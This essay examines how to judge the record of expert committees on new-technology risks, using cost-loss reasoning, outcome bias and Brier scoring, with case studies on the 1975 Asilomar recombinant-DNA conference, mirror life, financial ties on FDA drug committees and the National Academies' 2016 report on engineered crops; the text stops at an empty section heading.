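# The track record of expert committees in judging the risks of new technologies

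## What expert committees do, and how to tell whether one judged well

An expert committee is a group of people chosen for their knowledge to judge a technical question on which someone else will decide. Governments have consulted such committees about gene splicing, nuclear reactors, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence, often before anyone had experience of the technology's accidents. The members work from a charge, which is the written question and the limits that go with it. They answer with findings, recommendations and occasionally a probability.

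Expert committees leave the decision to others. In the United States, Congress wrote this into law in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Under the current text, in the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the committees' function is "advisory only", and the responsible official or agency decides what to do.

This division of labour makes a committee's record hard to assess. If a panel warns of an accident that never happens, it may have misjudged the danger. It may also have judged the danger correctly, and the accident was avoided by chance or because somebody took the panel's advice. Telling these explanations apart requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

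### Who convenes a committee, and who decides afterwards

Advisory bodies are commonly sorted by their distance from government. *Models of Science Advice* (2023), from the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), classes academies and think tanks as external, advisory committees and state agencies as mandated, and chief scientific advisers and in-house science services as internal. INGSA treats all of them as valid and none as a cure-all. The choice depends on the problem, the time frame, the need for confidentiality and often personal relationships. For assessing a track record, distance from government is less useful than knowing who convened the experts and who had to act on their answer.

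Scientists sometimes call the meeting themselves, as molecular biologists did at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the National Institutes of Health then turned their recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, later wrote stricter ones.

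The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private American bodies that do much of their work for federal agencies. Before anyone picks a panel's members, staff and the sponsor commissioning the study agree on the panel's charge, called the "statement of task". Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, a study should have a sponsor or other decision-maker who can act on the advice, and the sponsor and the public receive the report only after outside reviewers, who are anonymous to the committee, have finished reviewing it.

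A standing group can advise one client for decades. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has worked mainly for the US Department of Defense since 1960. In this arrangement, the client decides what to ask and may choose not to publish the answer.

Legislatures have at times employed their own experts. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office was meant to give Congress early indications of a technology's likely good and bad effects to consider when writing laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

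Emergency groups, such as Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), advise ministers during a crisis. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, says that advice in a crisis should be relevant, timely, trusted and actionable. Emergency groups often have to answer before the data are in, while academy panels can take longer.

A committee's form also affects what outsiders can check later. The National Academies keep old reports online, unrevised, even when the science has changed, which makes their committees unusually easy to hold to account. But they keep drafts and reviewers' comments confidential, so readers can't see what a committee took out. A group that advises one client in private may leave no public record.

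### Whether a committee was right, and whether anyone heeded it

A committee's accuracy and its influence need to be assessed separately, because it can have either without the other. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows recalled the Greek myth of Cassandra, whose forecasts of disaster were always accurate and always ignored. Accuracy is judged by studying the hazard, and influence by studying the decision the committee advised on. For example, Issues in Science and Technology credits a 2003 National Academies report on the polygraph with a crucial role in keeping lie detectors out of courtrooms, which is good evidence that the report was influential but not that it was correct.

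A committee's warning is a false alarm if the harm would not have occurred even without precautions. Its reassurance or silence about a harm is a missed warning if the harm then occurs.

A committee is overcautious if it advises precautions whose burden outweighs the harm they could be expected to prevent, given the evidence available at the time. To show this, a critic needs reasonable estimates, based on what was known when the members signed, of how likely and how large the harm was and how burdensome the precaution would be. The absence of harm over the next ten years doesn't show that the committee was overcautious. A committee can therefore raise a false alarm without being overcautious. It can also miss a warning without being careless, if the evidence at the time pointed to a negligible risk.

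Capture means that a committee's judgement bends towards the interests of those it assesses, or of those who fund or appoint it. People often confuse it with conflict of interest, a financial or professional stake that could bias a member, whether or not it does. A list of members' shareholdings therefore shows conflicts of interest, but not whether the committee was captured. Better evidence of capture would be conclusions that vary with members' ties when the data are the same, a draft that was softened after the sponsor saw it, or an independent panel that read the same studies and reached a different conclusion.

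Conflicts of interest can go unnoticed. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that at least three agencies had long appointed most or all committee members as "representatives" of outside groups. Representatives do not undergo conflict-of-interest review, yet the agencies were asking them for advice on the government's behalf. Pressure can also come from the government itself. The 1972 Act guards against improper influence by "the appointing authority" as well as by special interests. An appointing authority may just as easily want a committee to raise alarm as to offer reassurance.

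Advice is ignored, in the strict sense, if it reached the decision-maker in time and did not affect the decision. Advice that arrived too late failed for another reason. Researchers can tell whether advice was ignored by checking when it arrived and comparing what the official planned before it with what the official did afterward. American law creates such a record for presidential advisory committees. Within a year of a committee's public report, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or "reasons for inaction".

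Advice that a government declined to follow may still have influenced its decision. The OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* notes in its abstract that scientific evidence is rarely the only consideration in a policy decision. A minister who orders monitoring instead of the ban a panel proposed has not ignored the panel. Experts seldom follow up on their advice. Jan Piotrowski, reporting for SciDev.Net on OECD research, quoted its finding that advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when the advice is provided".

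### When a small probability justifies a warning

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for judging overcaution, called the cost-loss model. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise occurs with probability p. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L exceeds C, that is, when p exceeds C/L.

If C = 1 and L = 200, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. A committee that estimates the risk at 2% is right to advise the precaution, because the expected loss without it is 4 and the precaution costs 1. In 98 of every 100 such cases, on average, nothing would have happened even without the precaution. A critic who looked at any one of these cases afterwards would very probably find a false alarm, but would be wrong to call it a mistake. If the evidence had supported a risk of only 0.2%, the same advice would have been overcautious,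 because the expected loss would have been 0.4, less than the cost of the precaution.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios of the cost of a precaution to the loss it would prevent, which other researchers calculated for real users of forecasts: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The ratio may be much lower for a new technology whose worst accident would be a catastrophe, though a precaution such as a moratorium can also be expensive.

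The rule measures all consequences in a single unit. It assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the long-run average, which is a strange way to think about an accident that can happen only once. It also assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss. If the precaution would avert only half, the threshold in the example doubles to 1%.

Richardson also concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the costs and losses of the person who will use the forecast. A panel that reports "safe" has already applied a threshold, often without disclosing it, whereas reporting "2%" would let each client apply its own.

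A respectable argument for warning less often than the rule implies is that people stop listening after too many false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith assign costs to the fable. Responding to an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600, at $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even if up to 90% of his shouts prove false. But the villagers stopped responding when only about two in three of his alarms had been false.

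Roulston and Smith model public compliance as rising with the forecaster's warning threshold, so that a forecaster who warns only when the probability exceeds 60% gets 60% compliance. With forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a precaution that costs almost nothing, this assumption raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58%. But when high probabilities are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts average costs by less than 5%. They also concede that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. Fear of false alarms therefore seems a weak reason to keep quiet about an unlikely but very large danger.

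### Why outcomes alone mislead

People judge decisions by how they turned out, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, though 8% of patients die from it. The students, who were told these odds, rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

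Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 692 people online. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The bias appeared even among participants who had said outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. If nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision, and the results of many similar cases give some indication of the underlying odds. But verdicts on new technologies seldom come in long runs of similar cases.

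Heeding a warning can remove the evidence that it was right. Programmers spent the late 1990s repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and on 1 January 2000 little broke. A commenter on the forum post *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness* wrote, "There actually was a problem, and it was fixed". That may well be true, but the lack of failures doesn't prove it, because little would have broken if the bug had been harmless either. To tell a prevented harm from a false alarm, one has to look at the faults engineers found before they fixed them, at places that skipped the precaution, or at later experiments that measured the hazard directly.

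Much advice is also conditional. A panel may find a plant safe if the owner inspects it every year. If the owner skips the inspections and the plant fails, the failure does not show that the panel was wrong, though journalists may report that it was. Similarly, a forecast of disaster "if nothing changes" cannot be tested once something changes.

Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, so failures are better documented than successes. Later writers then choose from cases that are already famous. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) says he picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI. That is a sensible way to examine popular analogies, but it could not yield an error rate, which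 requires a list of cases chosen without regard to how they ended.

### Scoring probabilities

When committees do state probabilities, the Brier score can grade their forecasts over many cases. The score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

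Suppose there are ten separate risks, each with a true probability of 10%, and nobody takes precautions, since otherwise the outcomes would not test the forecasts. A well-informed committee says 10% each time, a complacent one says 0%, and an alarmist one says 20%. If one of the ten harms occurs, the well-informed committee is off by 0.1 nine times and by 0.9 once, so its average squared error is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. The complacent committee is exactly right nine times and off by 1 once, so its average squared error is 0.10.

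| Forecast for each risk | No harm occurs (35% chance) | One occurs (39%) | Two occur (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The well-informed committee gets the best score only when exactly one harm occurs, which happens 39% of the time. More than a third of the time no harm occurs, and the complacent committee scores best. In the remaining cases two or more harms occur, and the alarmist committee scores best. The problem is worse for rarer dangers. With ten risks of 1% each, there is a 90% chance that none occurs and the committee that said "zero" scores best. Even with a hundred such risks, the chance is 37%.

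The score also doesn't measure how costly the errors are. When one harm occurs, the complacent and the alarmist committees tie at 0.10. With C = 1 and L = 200, a client who followed the alarmists would have spent 10 on ten precautions, while a client who followed the complacent committee would have lost 200. Richardson found something similar in real weather forecasts. For heavy rain that fell on 2% of occasions, the Brier skill score (a rescaled version on which 1 is perfect) was only 0.06, but the same forecasts gave some users with low cost-loss ratios around 60% of the savings that perfect foresight would have brought.

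An assessor cannot tell a good committee from a complacent one by a handful of rare events, and many panels judge a single question and then disband. An assessor has to judge those panels by their reasoning, asking what the members knew, how they used it, and whether they admitted what they did not know. The National Academies similarly require reviewers of their draft reports to consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound, "not whether they concur with the findings".

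## Setting the question: the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists at two American university laboratories learned to cut DNA from different species, join the pieces into what is called recombinant DNA, and put it into a living cell, which copied it along with its own DNA. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. A vector carried the foreign DNA into the bacterium. The vector was either a virus that infects bacteria or a plasmid, which is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome.

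Biologists worried about using *E. coli* as the host. A researcher might splice DNA from a tumour virus into the bacteria and swallow some of them while pipetting by mouth, then a common practice. The bacteria could settle in the gut, multiply and spread to other people, some of whom would develop cancer years later. *Trust in Science*, an article on editing human embryos, lists genes for bacterial toxins and for antibiotic resistance among the other worries. Any of these accidents required the bacteria to escape, survive outside the laboratory, spread, and do harm with the DNA they carried, and in 1975 nobody had good estimates of how likely these steps were.

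### How the scientists came to write their own charge

Specialists had been uneasy for some years. In the summer of 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured at a summer school in Sicily on joining DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people there stayed up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

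In June 1973 a majority of those at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, in New Hampshire, voted to take their concern to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), the conference's co-chairs, wrote to the Academy's president that scientists might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They suggested a study committee, which could recommend guidelines if they seemed necessary.

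Berg organised the committee, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, they called for a voluntary moratorium on giving bacteria kinds of resistance genes that their species did not already have, and on linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids. They also advised researchers not to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids lightly, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. The moratorium was to last until an international meeting had discussed the hazards.

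Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, applied for a patent on the technique the same year. This was a conflict of interest, though they were asking for limits on work they stood to profit from.

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives a count of 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people who were doing or planning the experiments, and experts on the hazards. They did not seek official representatives of governments or agencies.

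The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that the scientists asked whether the pause in research should end and, if so, how they could do the work with the least risk to laboratory staff, the public, animals and plants. Most committees receive their charge from a client, but the scientists at Asilomar wrote their own, which was about accidents.

Deliberate misuse was outside the conference's scope. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people at the time regarded the problem of biological weapons as largely settled because governments had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

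It is less clear that the conference excluded ethics. GMWatch (2025), a website that campaigns against genetic engineering in farming, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organisers left out the larger ethical issues, including genetic intervention in humans, and concentrated "on the means, not the ends". The organisers' report does list "ethical and legal concerns" among the programme's five subjects, but the *Summary Statement* deals with containment, laboratory practice, training and further research, and makes no recommendation on ethics.

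The participants can hardly have overlooked the political and social implications of genetic engineering. The evening session in Sicily had covered them, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a lively public debate about "human genetic engineering" before the conference met. The best defence of the organisers is that they chose a question the participants could answer. Molecular biologists knew how bacteria grow and how laboratories work, but they had no special competence in arms control or the morality of altering people, and could not have acquired it in four days.

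The participants agreed quickly because the question was so narrow. The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day, and the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. They argued over how large the risks were, but almost all accepted that scientists must build containment into every experiment. The organisers dropped one section of the draft that had not been discussed, and attached their own outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

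### Matching the safeguards to the risk

The central rule of the *Summary Statement* is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It proposes four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

| Level | Type of experiment | Laboratory | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; plugged or mechanical pipettes | No special requirement |
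| Low | New organisms that, on available information, are not appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, with safer ones as they appear |
| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; negative air pressure | Only ones with an appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside |
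| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks; showers and changes of clothes; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

Biological containment, the right-hand column, was the conference's main technical idea. Physical containment relies on barriers such as walls and cabinets. Biological containment means choosing a bacterium that cannot live in nature, for example because it needs a nutrient only the laboratory supplies, and a vector that can grow only in that bacterium. When the two are combined, their chances of failure roughly multiply. To use invented figures, if a laboratory lets out one cell in a million, and one escaped cell in a million survives, then only one cell in a million million escapes and survives. This calculation fails if a single mistake defeats both barriers, as when an ordinary strain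 contaminates the weakened one. The organisers therefore told researchers to test their weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

In 1975, a biologist who wanted to put random fragments of human DNA into *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because the *Summary Statement* judged DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates, especially primates, more likely than other animal DNA to conceal viral genes that could cause disease in people. With frog DNA, the biologist could have used a low-risk laboratory and the safest host available. After purifying a human fragment, learning what it did and judging it non-toxic, the biologist could move it to a low-risk laboratory and use existing vectors. If the fragment turned out to contain a toxin gene, the work had to stop, because the conference wanted such experiments deferred. It also wanted to defer work with DNA from highly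 pathogenic organisms, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

The organisers admitted that these assignments were guesses. They called them "interim" and expected to revise them up or down. They also listed what they needed to find out, starting with whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

### The rules and their relaxation

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, issued guidelines that ended the moratorium. The guidelines kept the matching principle, with four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and separate grades for weakened hosts. Rice University traces today's biosafety levels, used by laboratories around the world, to the Asilomar conference.

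Private companies could ignore the guidelines, but in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they had to follow the city's stricter rules. Biogen still built its pilot plant there. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), it did so because the rules were consistent, transparent and enforceable.

In the late 1970s, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested the feared accident directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The test covered only one virus in laboratory strains of one bacterium, so it could not show that every experiment was safe, but it was close to the case that had worried people most. From the end of the decade, the NIH relaxed the guidelines in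 stages, moving most experiments to lower containment or exempting them.

After the rules were relaxed, laboratories did a vast number of these experiments with few precautions, and manufacturers grew engineered organisms at industrial scale to make drugs such as insulin. No known epidemic followed, so the 1974 warning was very probably a false alarm for ordinary experiments. Nobody can say whether it was also a false alarm for the most dangerous pathogens, because laboratories still handle them under containment.

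### What happened in the areas left out

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Berg's committee had asked biologists to put off similar experiments because it feared an accident.

The omission of weapons should not count as a misjudgement by the people at Asilomar, because their charge did not cover them. A statement from the conference would not have stopped a secret state programme either. But because the organisers left out misuse, the resulting rules covered only the accidental escape of organisms, not their deliberate release. A comparable list of experiments open to misuse did not appear until 2004, in the National Academies' Fink report. In 2011 two research groups disclosed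 that they had made bird flu spread between mammals, and virologists have argued about such work ever since.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, and scientists again faced the question that Weiner said Asilomar had excluded. The conference foresaw problems from large-scale use in medicine, industry and agriculture but left them for later. Containment rules offer little help with organisms that people release on purpose, such as the engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria that American farmers now use on millions of acres.

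### Three verdicts on 1975

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who has studied the Asilomar conference, says people remember it in one of three ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as needless harm to science, or as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

Admirers of Asilomar can point to its speed. Seven months passed between the published warning and a set of graded rules, and the NIH had made these conditions of funding by the following year. Few governments or committees dealing with new technologies have moved so fast since. The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Cernea Clark notes that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work, and one agency funded much of it. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports one scientist's view that such a meeting could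 hardly happen again, because the tools are now cheap and widespread. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when they are few and share a funder, but much weaker evidence about a crowded commercial field. AI researchers still chose the same venue for a meeting on their own subject in 2009.

Some signatories came to think they had done harm. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, later loudly criticized the letter he had signed. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg's reluctance to say whether he regretted speaking out. The critics' best evidence is the polyoma experiment and the uneventful decades that followed it.

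None of that evidence existed in February 1975, so it cannot settle whether the conference was overcautious. The cost-loss threshold, C/L, offers a way to judge the decision, although nobody costed the precautions at the time and the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the pause, the new equipment and the delayed research cost $50 million in all, and an epidemic from an escaped organism would cost $50 billion. The precautions were then worthwhile if the chance of such an epidemic, over all the experiments of the next few years, was above 1 in 1,000.

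An expert in 1975 could not have shown that the chance was smaller than that. The *Summary Statement* says that "nothing is known" about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or plants. An expert who put the figure at 1 in 100,000 might have been right, but would have been guessing, because there were no data until a few years later.

The threshold also differs between precautions. Forbidding people to pipette by mouth costs almost nothing, so even a minute risk justifies it, but only a substantial risk justifies air locks and incinerated exhaust. The conference matched containment to risk, and so applied a rough cost-loss rule to each experiment. On these grounds the 1975 decision looks like a false alarm, but not an overcautious one. Overcaution better describes the last years of strict rules, when evidence of safety was accumulating and the NIH was still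 relaxing them in stages.

The remaining criticism concerns scientists' power to regulate themselves. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's legacy lies more in the approach to self-regulation it established than in any specific rule. Admirers hold up this approach as a model in which scientists take responsibility for governing themselves and the public trusts them in return. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, has similarly argued that the scientists made themselves the obvious people to manage the danger by defining it as something laboratories could contain.

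Much in the organisers' report supports this. The organisers drew many of their guests from those who were doing or planning the experiments. They had promised participants that their recordings of the proceedings would serve only as an archive, and they recommended that the Academy forbid anyone to copy or distribute them. The only section of the draft that nobody discussed seems to have been about enforcement.

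Yet if the aim was to keep control, it did not work for long. The organisers had let in 21 journalists, and within two years a federal agency, Congress and a city council had all taken up the matter. Scientists clearly chose the question, but the record does not show that they did so to shut others out. The consequences for weapons and human genetics would have been the same whatever their motive.

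### The 2025 anniversary meeting

Campos and the other organisers designed the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, with these criticisms in mind. More than 300 people came, about twice as many as in 1975. Cernea Clark lists biologists, regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and journalists, as well as a cohort of 60 younger "next-generation leaders". According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2025), about 75 attendees threw sand into a pit on the beach in a "burial ceremony" for the original conference.

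The agenda covered much of what the first meeting had left out. It had five themes: pathogen research and biological weapons, the overlap of AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, the use of engineered organisms outside containment, and the future of biotechnology.

The wider question did not produce a common statement. Participants instead spent three months drafting and endorsing separate texts, which they called entreaties. Rice University has published 27 of them, including one that condemns biological weapons and others on AI and the release of organisms into the environment. Each entreaty needed the endorsement of at least 10% of attendees, or some thirty people, but this threshold does not show how many opposed it. An agency that consulted the entreaties would have to choose among 27 texts, whereas the NIH in 1976 could turn a single agreed text into rules.

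Opening the guest list did not satisfy everyone either. Naomi Kosmehl, who attended for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, gave her account, *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025), the subtitle "Move fast, don't ask questions". Other campaigners issued a counter-statement, although GMWatch reports that they too named mirror life as a threat.

The meeting came closest to agreement on mirror life. Slides published by the National Academies quote the report in *Science* that "no one argued" that the benefits of creating it outweigh the risks. The participants reached no consensus on AI, synthetic cells, dangerous pathogens or engineered farm bacteria. Biosafety Now, in *spineless again*, found it odd that they could agree about a hypothetical organism but not about novel viruses already in laboratory freezers.

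### Mirror life since the warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each.

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which several of them had once hoped to make. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror bacteria. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. The group also published a 299-page technical report and estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the group does not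 believe that anyone is now trying, although the Congressional Research Service records two American grants towards mirror cells in 2019.

Like the 1974 warning about recombinant DNA, the warning about mirror life came from specialists in the field before any accident. Researchers could test the fear about recombinant DNA by giving altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory, and within five years data had replaced the biologists' guesses of 1975. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that nobody can confirm some of the worst predictions about mirror bacteria without making the bacteria, so those predictions may remain untested.

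Experts differ in their guesses about mirror organisms. The scientists who wrote the warning convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies for a workshop on the subject. In the National Academies' 2026 proceedings, individual speakers suggested that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism, that it is too early to identify measures to reduce the risk, and that researchers should try to narrow the gap between experts' assessments.

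Governments and international bodies have begun to act anyway. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks as "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium. In July the United States stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (policy summarised in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, found that a footnote in the policy covers the creation of mirror organisms. On 28 and 29 September scientists met in Singapore to work on recommendations.

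There is no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror life, and many of the existing restrictions don't cover privately funded work, just as the NIH guidelines didn't in 1976. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges the United States to engage China in particular, because a mirror organism from any country could endanger all countries.

The potential loss from a ban helps to explain where agreement ends. Few people see any use for a mirror bacterium beyond the achievement of making one, so little would be lost by forgoing it, and even a very small chance of catastrophe justifies a ban. Mirror-image molecules have clearer uses. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid, but the techniques for making larger mirror molecules are also steps towards a mirror cell. Critics at a National Academies workshop objected that the 2024 warning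 did not specify which of these precursor technologies scientists should be allowed to pursue. In their Straits Times article, the co-hosts of the Singapore meeting propose increasing scrutiny as research comes closer to a self-replicating organism. Scientists have not agreed on the point at which work should stop.

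## Choosing the members: conflicts of interest and committees that disagreed

Many of the biologists at Asilomar knew the work best and had the most to lose from strict limits. Anyone who appoints a committee on a new technology, such as one of today's AI panels, has the same problem, because the people who understand the technology usually build it, study it on public grants or advise its makers for a fee. Outsiders have no such stake, but they may need a year to learn what insiders already know, and may have to trust insiders for much of it.

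The shortage is worst when a technology is young, because the field does not yet have the retired engineers, rival schools of thought and experienced regulators that a mature field can draw on.

### Disclosure, recusal and balance

The mildest remedy is disclosure, in which members list their shares, patents, grants and fees so that readers can discount their views accordingly. Under a recusal rule, a member with a stake in a particular question stays out of the discussion or the vote. A convener can also accept that everyone has leanings and choose members whose leanings differ. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such balance on committees that advise the American government.

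Disclosing conflicts of interest leaves any bias in place and relies on somebody else to correct for it. Recusal can remove the members who know most from a small panel. Balance depends on which differences the convener thinks are important, so a panel split evenly between companies and universities may still consist entirely of enthusiasts for the technology.

Agencies also make exceptions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that, as of 2006, the FDA regularly let members with financial ties take part when it judged that the interest was too small to affect their integrity and that its need for their services outweighed the conflict. Congress has since tightened the rules and then loosened them.

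Adding members of the public to a committee does not remove conflicts of interest. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of the scientists on its committees.

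### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

FDA drug committees offer a rare chance to measure how financial ties affect votes, because each member votes on specific questions about a named company's product. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with no ties to any affected company with those who had ties to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review), its competitors, or both.

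Her results are odds ratios, so 1.49 means that a member's odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times those of a member without ties. The last column below converts them into percentages, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
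| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

An appointments officer who simply counted ties would therefore suspect the wrong experts. Someone who consults for five rival firms has more ties to disclose, but in these data the bias appears among experts who work for only one. Perhaps the rival interests cancel out, or perhaps firms all seek out the same few experts because those experts are good.

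The study cannot show how much of the difference is due to money. Companies may recruit advisers who already like their drugs and would have voted the same way unpaid. A vote for the sponsor may also have been right, and Pham-Kanter did not test whether the drugs later proved safe.

One biased member seldom changes the result. On average, about 13 members vote on each question. If the other 12 each vote at random, they split six to six about 23% of the time, and the thirteenth member decides the result only in those cases. Raising that member's chance of a favourable vote from 50% to 60% changes about 2% of outcomes, and raising it to 83% changes about 7.5%. Real committees talk before they vote, so a persuasive member could change more outcomes than this.

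### The National Academies' panel on engineered crops

Most panels on new technologies sign a single report, so nobody can compare their members' votes. In 2016 a National Academies committee of 20 published such a report on genetically engineered crops. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe to eat than other foods. It also found that the crops had not noticeably sped up the growth of American yields, and that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers.

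A year later, Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, reported that six of the 20 members had at least one financial conflict of interest that the report should have disclosed. The report had disclosed no conflicts. Krimsky and Schwab also identified institutional conflicts at the National Academies.

The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy and that the critics had unfairly substituted their own definition of a conflict. The reply is correct in that the two sides used different definitions, but a reader of the 2016 report had no way to apply either one. The critics also had a stake, since Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against engineered crops.

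Two of the panel's conclusions, on yields and on weeds, were unwelcome to seed companies, which is some evidence that the ties did not affect its findings. The European Commission, which had no reason to please American seed companies, had reached a similar view on safety in 2010 after funding 130 research projects.

The main findings have held up so far. Nobody has produced convincing evidence since 2016 that eating approved engineered crops harms people, and resistance among weeds and insects has continued to spread. The six members' ties therefore seem to have done little damage to the science. They damaged the panel's credibility more, and the Academies could have avoided most of that damage by disclosing the ties in a paragraph.

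### Two bird-flu papers and three meetings

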